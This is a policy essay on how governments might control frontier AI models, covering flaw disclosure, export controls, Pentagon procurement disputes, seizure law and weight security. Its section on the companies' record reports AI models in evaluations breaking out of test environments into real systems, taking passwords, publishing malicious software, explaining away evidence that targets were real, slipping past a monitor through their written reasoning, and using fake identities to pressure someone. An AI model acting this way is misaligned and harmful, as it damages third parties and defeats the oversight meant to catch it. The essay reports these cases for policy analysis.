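A 2019 U.S. law requires an intelligence agency to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days of any significant change in how it decides which flaws to submit. A decision to exempt flaws found with AI would surely count. The agency would have to write an unclassified report but could put the details in a classified annex, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish either.

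The same flaw would be handled differently if Anthropic found it. The company's policy is to have a person check each finding, tell the software's maker first and publish later on a set timetable, according to SecPod's *What happens after Mythos finds a vulnerability*. Moving custody of the models from companies to the state could therefore change how thousands of flaws are handled. Under the present rules, a state laboratory would send the flaws it found to a board where the CIA and the NSA vote. A government could adopt Anthropic's policy for its own laboratory, but the spy agencies would have reason to object.

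The Treasury consults the NSA in running the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. A company might therefore hesitate to report an unpatched flaw unless officials promised that the NSA would not use the report for an attack.

### A flaw in a common router

Suppose an NSA analyst runs Mythos on the software of a cheap router made for homes and small offices. The model finds a flaw that lets anyone take over the router through the internet. Several million Americans own this router, and so do many people in a country the NSA spies on, including officials who work from home.

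Hacking tools that leaked in 2016 and are widely attributed to the NSA relied on flaws in network equipment from companies such as Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey pointed out in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that American companies and critical infrastructure used the same equipment for protection, and he asked whether the NSA should have told Cisco about the flaws in its equipment.

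The NSA would probably recommend keeping the router flaw secret. A router handles all of a household's internet traffic, and a spy who controls one can also use it to hide where another attack comes from. The Department of Homeland Security would point to the millions of Americans who own the router. Home routers usually fall outside companies' network defences, and criminals and intelligence agencies routinely attack them, according to Healey (2026) in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*.

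Reporting the flaw protects those owners only if the patch reaches them. Healey writes that organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch, while the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in about five years. Home users may never install it. If the routers update themselves, the maker can fix most of them within days, and the case for reporting is very strong. If owners have to install the patch by hand, publishing the flaw may at first help attackers more than owners. The board might then prefer to warn only the maker and a few large internet providers.

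But even a private warning has become risky. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If an employee at one provider mentions that something is wrong with a certain router's login page, that may be enough for an attacker with a good model to find the flaw. The risk is smaller if the board warns fewer people and the maker fixes the flaw sooner.

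### How long a secret lasts

The case for keeping the router flaw depends on how soon someone else will find it. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates. The research organisation RAND studied flaws from a private seller and found that they generally lasted about seven years before someone reported them or the maker removed them by accident. RAND estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stock like this within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in software such as web browsers and Android phones, and estimated that someone else found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year.

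The estimates differ partly because a seller's stock consists of flaws that others have so far missed, while the second study used flaws that somebody had already reported. The table extends each estimate over several years, assuming a constant yearly rate.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent | 6 percent | 16 percent | 25 percent |
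| 15 percent | 15 percent | 39 percent | 56 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 49 percent | 67 percent |

At the lowest rate, the NSA could keep the router flaw for five years and probably still be the only one who knew about it. Both studies describe a time when finding such a flaw took a skilled person weeks or months. In 2026, many more people can look. Suppose that each group with a strong model has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw in a year. The chance that at least one group finds it that year is 65 percent with ten groups working independently, and 96 percent with thirty.

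Real groups aren't fully independent, because similar models tend to find and miss similar flaws. This lowers the chance that at least one of thirty groups finds a flaw that nobody has found yet. But if Mythos has already found a flaw, the similarity raises the chance that another group will find it too, because Mythos's success shows that models of this kind can find it.

Open-weight models took about six months to match Mythos Preview at attacking networks. This suggests an agency that finds a flaw with the newest model may have it to itself for a few months, after which the risk that others will find it rises quickly. The board's yearly review is too slow for this, and a review every three months would be closer to the pace at which rivals catch up. The agency would also lose less by reporting a flaw than it used to, since the same model can probably find another way in.

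A reasonable argument for keeping a flaw is that reporting it may do little to make a product safer. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, says AI is exposing decades of flaws left by an industry that put speed before security, according to Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). If the router has fifty serious flaws, reporting one leaves 49, and the maker may already have more reports than it can handle. The argument is weaker for the flaws an agency wants to keep, because those reliably get it into a system and are the ones the maker should fix first.

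### EternalBlue

Theft can also expose a flaw that a government has kept secret. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and reportedly used it for more than five years, with an exploit called EternalBlue. When the agency learned it had lost the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

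In May, attackers used the exploit in WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June. It used the same exploit, among others, and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

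Neither attacker needed to find the flaw, because the NSA had already built a reliable exploit for it. That November, the Trump administration published the revised VEP charter amid growing concern about the government hoarding exploits, The Washington Times (2017) reported. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) treats the two attacks as examples of how the government's interests conflict when it uses such flaws.

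After the attacks, Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended keeping some flaws secret. *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, on Schneier on Security, quotes his argument that agencies must "adequately safeguard" the flaws they keep and that customers must plan and pay for upgrades. His point about customers is fair, because Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck. But customers would have had years to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it. The agency has kept what it learned in those years secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it was worth the damage.

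The case against keeping such a flaw secret has since grown stronger. In 2017, most criminals needed a leak to get an exploit as good as EternalBlue. Now a group with a strong open-weight model might find the flaw and write the exploit itself, even if the agency's copy never leaked.

### Who checks

The law on the VEP mainly requires reports to Congress. Each year, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they reported to makers or the public, and how many they excluded, by category. This report is classified, but the director must publish an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws reported and the number since patched.

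The 2023 appendix left out the second number because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. So nobody in the process can easily tell whether reporting flaws gets them fixed. The annual counts also don't have to show how many flaws came from AI models. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend. The committees probably wouldn't notice that the NSA was keeping hundreds of flaws found with Mythos unless a member asked.

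Private briefings can fill some of the gaps, but they are easy to misunderstand. According to the Economist editor's post, a US official said Senator Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat, had misunderstood the NSA director's briefing on the Mythos test of classified systems. Lawmakers can't easily correct such a mistake in public when the facts are secret. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified records and check whether staff follow the rules, but none has published a review of the NSA's use of Mythos.

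The rest of the process is policy, which can lapse and which a president can change without a vote in Congress. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 the NSA was the only agency that reviewed its flaws, and it did so internally. Healey worried in early 2025 that the new administration might reverse the default and keep flaws unless there was a reason to report them. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes preventing this by writing the process into law with disclosure as the default. The annual review has no deadline for flaws found with AI, and a statute could add one.

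### What the supplier can see and refuse

On a classified network run by the NSA, Anthropic would normally see only what the agency chose to show it. Its engineers inside the agency may see more, but secrecy rules would presumably stop them from telling their managers or the public. The company would have no independent way to check whether Mythos was processing Americans' data. It might never learn that the model had found a flaw in software Anthropic itself uses.

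The company has more power before it delivers a model than afterwards. It can refuse to sign, insist on limits, hold back the next version or withdraw its engineers. Its dispute with the Pentagon showed that it was willing to lose money over such limits. But its stated objections did not include hacking foreign governments, and if the Financial Times' sources are right, it has helped the NSA prepare to do so.

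Anthropic's bargaining position may also weaken. It reportedly got its terms from the White House partly because its model was the only good one that would run on the NSA's older chips. The Decoder reports that the White House has since approved $9 billion for new chips, although Congress still has to agree. With those chips, the NSA could turn to OpenAI or another supplier with fewer conditions.

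While a company still has that leverage, it could ask for a contract that requires the NSA to send every serious flaw the model finds through the VEP. If the NSA keeps a flaw secret, the contract could require it to tell the software's maker after six months unless the board votes again to keep it secret. An inspector general would have to check compliance, since Anthropic couldn't.

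## What the law lets a government take, block or demand

Anthropic could bargain with the NSA because a company can normally refuse to sell. The US government has several legal powers it could use to respond to a refusal or to block sales to others. Congress wrote most of them with steel mills, weapons parts and foreign saboteurs in mind. In 2026, the Trump administration used two of them against Anthropic and threatened to use a third.

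### Export controls and the June shutdown

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern which American goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad. The department usually proposes a change to the rules and invites comments. In urgent cases, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that officials have used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

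Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and officials soon heard of a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its public statement. The official's and Sacks's accounts are some evidence for Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing it, but both come from the administration's side.

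The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

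The directive's wording let Anthropic keep serving American citizens and permanent residents. But the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay "locked down", perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Transformer concludes that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too and used export law because it was available. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June fits this conclusion, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved which organisations got it back, although export law gives him no general power to choose a company's American customers.

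The department then lifted the controls after 18 days. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that both models were about to return.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis weak. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to all foreign nationals and didn't specify what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

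The government relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the code to India. The rule applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Letting a foreign employee copy a model's weights probably counts as a release, because the weights are the technology.

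Ordinary customers get answers from Anthropic's servers but never receive the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. According to the essay, Commerce therefore probably had no authority to cut off foreign customers in the United States.

The government's best reply is that a rival with access to a model can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering a finished program's source code, which is also slow and imperfect. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though they can be reverse-engineered. That is a strong argument about the current rules, but the department might persuade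 a court that distillation is a bigger danger than reverse engineering.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are hacking tools. A working exploit that Fable 5 wrote for a customer in Moscow might therefore be an export. This would justify blocking exploits, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate exploits from harmless answers. The letter also named the models themselves, not particular kinds of answers.

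In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use. Emergency sanctions law is also hard to use, because it exempts "informational materials".

The case for the directive, as Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that if officials think dangerous knowledge is reaching foreigners, the cautious course is to stop it first and argue about the technical details later. But a court is unlikely to hear that argument, because the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies. A company would have to show that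 Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls about a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it, which let officials keep two leading models off the open market for more than two weeks on a doubtful legal theory.

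Export controls are much weaker against open-weight models, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already published widely.

### Procurement and the "any lawful use" clause

The government is also a large customer and can set terms for what it buys. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department's dispute with Anthropic had begun the previous autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes much of what followed.

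Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. The company's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so hacking was not in dispute. The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

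Hegseth thought a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the label and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a jet engine maker from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban, but it never withdrew the order.

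The Pentagon issued the formal label twice, under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law that grew out of concerns in 2010 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: the court blocks the label for the time being | 8 April: the court leaves the label in force |
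| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The first law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that this definition covers secret tampering, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found no evidence that Anthropic could change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

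Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She noted that a Pentagon official was still negotiating with the company on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, and told Amodei "we are very close here". The government later sought the company's help with Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington took almost the opposite view of the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing some military tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once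 blocked work that government users wanted. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Katsas has a point about future versions, because Anthropic trains each one and the Pentagon can't read its intentions from the weights. But ordinary tests would probably catch a model that refused common military tasks, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, though Congress's statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

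Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which even Lin said the Pentagon could do. But the label also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

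If the September ruling stands, it will affect other AI companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, says the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic warns in its petition that the Pentagon could punish American companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

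Procurement law lets officials decide how the government itself will use a model, if they can find a willing seller. The label can also make a company lose a lot of business. But neither power lets officials stop the company from selling its model to a bank.

### Forcing a company to supply a model

Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Under its main power, a president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other orders. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators.

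If the Pentagon ordered a copy of Mythos 5 for a classified network, the Act might well cover the order, because Anthropic already supplies models for such networks. An order for a model without Anthropic's two limits would be harder to defend. Commerce Department rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could argue that its limits are among those terms, and that a version retrained to refuse less is a different product that it doesn't provide.

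The government would reply that a company could defeat the whole Act by writing its objections into its standard contract. No court has decided this question for AI. Lin pointed out that the threat to use the Act was also hard to reconcile with the supply chain label, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger.

A president can more easily use the Defense Production Act to get information. In 2023, President Biden used it to order developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but he or a successor could issue a similar one without a new law. Such an order could require a company to report how well an unreleased model hacks, but it wouldn't by itself let officials block the release.

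The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president take over a company, although Ackerman proposed using it that way. The original Act allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

### Seizure and the steel mills

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman thought they couldn't do without the steel. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power.

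Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action and the least when he acts against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI company by decree would be in a weak position, since Congress has let the broadest seizure power expire. He could argue that a hacking model is a graver emergency than a steel strike, but Truman lost even though the country was at war.

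The 1948 law on the military draft still gives the president one narrow power to seize facilities. It applies when a company refuses to fill an order for an article that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. The president may then take over the company's plant or other facility and run it to produce the article. Nobody has tested whether a copy of a model is an "article". Even if it is, the power is meant for filling a military order, so it would be a poor basis for running Anthropic's whole business or choosing its civilian customers.

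### What a seizure would cost

Congress could authorise a seizure, but the government would still have to pay. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. The clause covers many kinds of property, including company shares, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that it can cover trade secrets. A company forced to hand over its secret weights would therefore have a good claim to compensation.

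Taking control of a company might cost a government much less than buying all of it. Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all the shares would cost $200 million, while taking 51 percent would cost $102 million and still let the government choose the board.

Suppose the company also has one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes but no right to any profits. If a court considered only the profits, it would value the share at nothing. If it decided control was worth 20 percent of the company's value, the government would owe $40 million, less than half the price of the ordinary majority stake.

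| What the government takes | Compensation |
|---|---|
| All 100 million ordinary shares | $200 million |
| 51 million ordinary shares | $102 million |
| The special share, with control valued at 20 percent | $40 million |

Anthropic plans to have two shares of this kind, one for its founders and one for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Porcaro argues that whoever took both would effectively control the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking, 51 percent of the company would cost $714 billion. If control were valued at 20 percent of the company, the two shares would cost $280 billion. The 20 percent is illustrative, and a court might choose a much lower or higher figure.

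Courts generally measure compensation by what the owner lost, not what the government gained, which helps Porcaro's argument. The founders would lose control of the company but keep their ordinary shares. The other shareholders would lose no votes, and Anthropic has already warned in its filing that the trust may act against their financial interests. They could still sue if the government ran the company so badly that their shares became worthless.

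Porcaro accepts that courts might be sceptical of such a seizure and that engineers could leave. Under the steel mills ruling, a president would also need authority from Congress, whatever the discount. If Congress wanted only to stop dangerous releases, it could regulate them and pay nothing in most cases.

### Free speech

A developer could also argue that an order to withdraw or change a model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, programmers made this argument about encryption software. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad or post it online.

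Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that requiring him to ask permission before publishing it was unconstitutional. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which set the ruling aside, but the government loosened its rules before the judges decided the case. Another appeals court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

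These rulings didn't make all code immune from regulation. In 1996, a judge in Washington let the government restrict the export of a disk containing encryption code, although anyone could export the same code printed in a book. In 2001, a New York appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but said the government could regulate what code does, as long as the regulation isn't meant to suppress an idea and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A court following this approach would probably uphold a narrow rule against distributing working exploits.

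Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand or learns an idea by reading them. Rozenshtein argued on these grounds in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Vagle considers the question open.

Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it often does, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied that a model's answers are nobody's speech, since neither the developer nor the user decides what they will be.

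If Volokh and his colleagues are right, a broad shutdown is much easier to challenge than a filter against exploits. The June directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 away from people using it to write letters or study history. The Legion Legaltech suit made the related claim that the model and its answers are informational materials.

An order to retrain a model could raise the opposite problem by requiring a company's engineers to write something against their will. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling on that argument.

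Anthropic's most successful free-speech argument has been that officials retaliated against it for what the company and Amodei said in public. Lin ruled that they had. The law has long protected this kind of speech for companies in any industry, and the argument doesn't depend on weights or code. It can stop officials from retaliating, but it gives a company no right to release a dangerous model, and the appeals court in Washington didn't accept it even for the supply chain label.

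### What a president can reach without Congress

| Kind of control | Existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Accepting shares that a company agrees to give up | No general power to seize a company |
| Custody | Buying a copy, or perhaps ordering one under the Defense Production Act | The company may reject the terms |
| Release | Export controls | Doubtful for hosted models, and little use for weights already published |
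| Use | Contract terms for the government's own use | No general power over what other customers do |
| Oversight | Requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, plus voluntary tests | Reports alone don't block a release |

Ownership is the form of control a president is least able to take. OpenAI could agree to give 5 percent of its shares to the government, but a president would need Congress to take half of them by force. Custody is easier to take if the government accepts a copy of the model and lets the company keep its own. The NSA could run the model from that copy, but this wouldn't stop anyone else from getting one.

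The president's practical power exceeds his clear legal authority most when he tries to control a model's release. Export controls probably cover sending model weights abroad, but it is doubtful that they cover giving customers access to a hosted model. Even so, most companies will probably obey a doubtful order or negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. Obeying would lose them sales every day until a court ruled, but defying the order would risk heavy penalties. The legal doubts matter more if a president wants to keep a model off the market for a year, because a judge would then have time to decide.

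A president can decide how federal agencies use the models they have bought, within the law and their contracts, but has much less power over how a hospital in Ohio uses the same model to check its own software. Officials can ask the developer to change the filters for everyone and hint at another export letter if it refuses, but no statute clearly gives them the power to order the change.

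## Whether companies or governments guard the models better

A government that obtained a copy of a model under any of these powers would also have to guard it. In arguing for a state project, Aschenbrenner assumes that a government would do this better than a company. That is more plausible for some dangers than for others. The dangers are that someone may steal the weights, that someone may use a hosted model without permission, and that the model itself may go beyond its task and break into systems nobody told it to attack.

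Companies are probably more exposed to theft than governments. They hire quickly, connect their offices to the internet and run models in other firms' data centres. An intelligence agency can vet its staff for months and keep a model on an isolated network. But foreign spies also try hardest to get into these agencies, and vetted employees have taken secrets from them.

Unauthorised use is mainly a problem for companies, because every customer and contractor is a possible way in. Hosted models are also open to distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a White House memo in April said that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were doing this on an industrial scale. An agency with a few hundred users avoids most of these risks, but outsiders would find it harder to learn if one of them misused the model.

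Whether a model goes beyond its task depends more on how its holder runs it than on who the holder is. A model on a sealed network can't reach outsiders, but hacking a foreign government requires a connection to the target and a model without the usual safeguards. An agency that uses models this way may therefore run a higher risk than a company that only tests them.

### The companies' record

Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, but a small group of unauthorised users got into it on the day the company announced it, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported. When Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, the group still had access, though it had apparently not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity had gone beyond its vendors or affected its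 own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The group never got the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

The testing incidents came to light in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment run by the security firm Irregular. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

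In one case, the model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed anything. A wider search in August found a fourth case, from January, that Anthropic had missed.

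Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures than failures of the models. It revised that view in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

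In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models may have improved, but they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's written reasoning.

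Meta's model escaped during a test that Irregular ran and exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that OpenAI's models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. This connects the testing problem to theft, since a model that can break into its developer's network might reach the model weights. Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself out in the three cases it reported in July.

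The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, had a similar problem. In August, it disclosed that models it was testing had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations, ABC News reported. One had created fake identities to pressure somebody into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had the companies' cyber filters switched off, to test the models' full capabilities. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That time isn't comparable with Anthropic's months, which were how long the company took to notice its problem.

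The companies have put a lot of work into fixing their security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April. Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the model weights and, by default, blocked its computing clusters from sending data out. By its own account, it overlooked model tests in this effort, especially those run by outsiders. It now asks outside testers to isolate their test environments, check the isolation before each test and monitor the model in real time.

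Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run was partly an admission that its security was not yet good enough. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the next models required a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". One commenter on the post asked whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't rule that out, but Anthropic would look very bad if an employee revealed that the delay was fake.

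### The state's record

The Shadow Brokers, the group that published EternalBlue, first appeared online in August 2016, offering hacking tools they said came from the NSA. No public inquiry has established who they were or how they got the tools. Investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had been taking home classified files for about two decades, and that Nghia Hoang Pho, who worked in the agency's hacking unit, had done so for about five years. Both men went to prison, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

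The NSA had promised reforms after Edward Snowden, another contractor, leaked its surveillance files in 2013. In August 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had not fully carried them out and had failed to effectively reduce the number of people with privileged access to its systems.

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools and manuals under the name Vault 7. An internal task force reported on the loss that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force found that the hacking unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. Staff shared administrators' passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. An employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016, and the CIA learned of it only when WikiLeaks published, about a year later.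 If a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. He received a 40-year sentence in 2024, partly for other crimes. Such penalties may deter some insiders but can't recover stolen files.

Governments have also lost files to outside hackers. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) mentions the theft of government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Those records included background checks on millions of people, which could help a foreign intelligence service find someone to bribe or blackmail at an agency or an AI company.

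These cases are several years old, and the agencies may have improved since. Weights may also be easier to protect than hacking tools, because people using a model need only its answers, so the weights can stay on a few locked-down servers. Officers often need their own copy of a hacking tool, and the target can capture it when they send it into a foreign network. Even so, these cases give little reason to think that moving weights into a spy agency would by itself make them safe, since one CIA employee got around vetting, guards and secrecy laws that companies lack.

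### What would stop a capable state

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets the usual standard. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's publication of the same title. Knowing how to secure a system evidently doesn't guarantee doing it, since Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report and his firm still ran the misconfigured tests.

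| Security level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion and several years |

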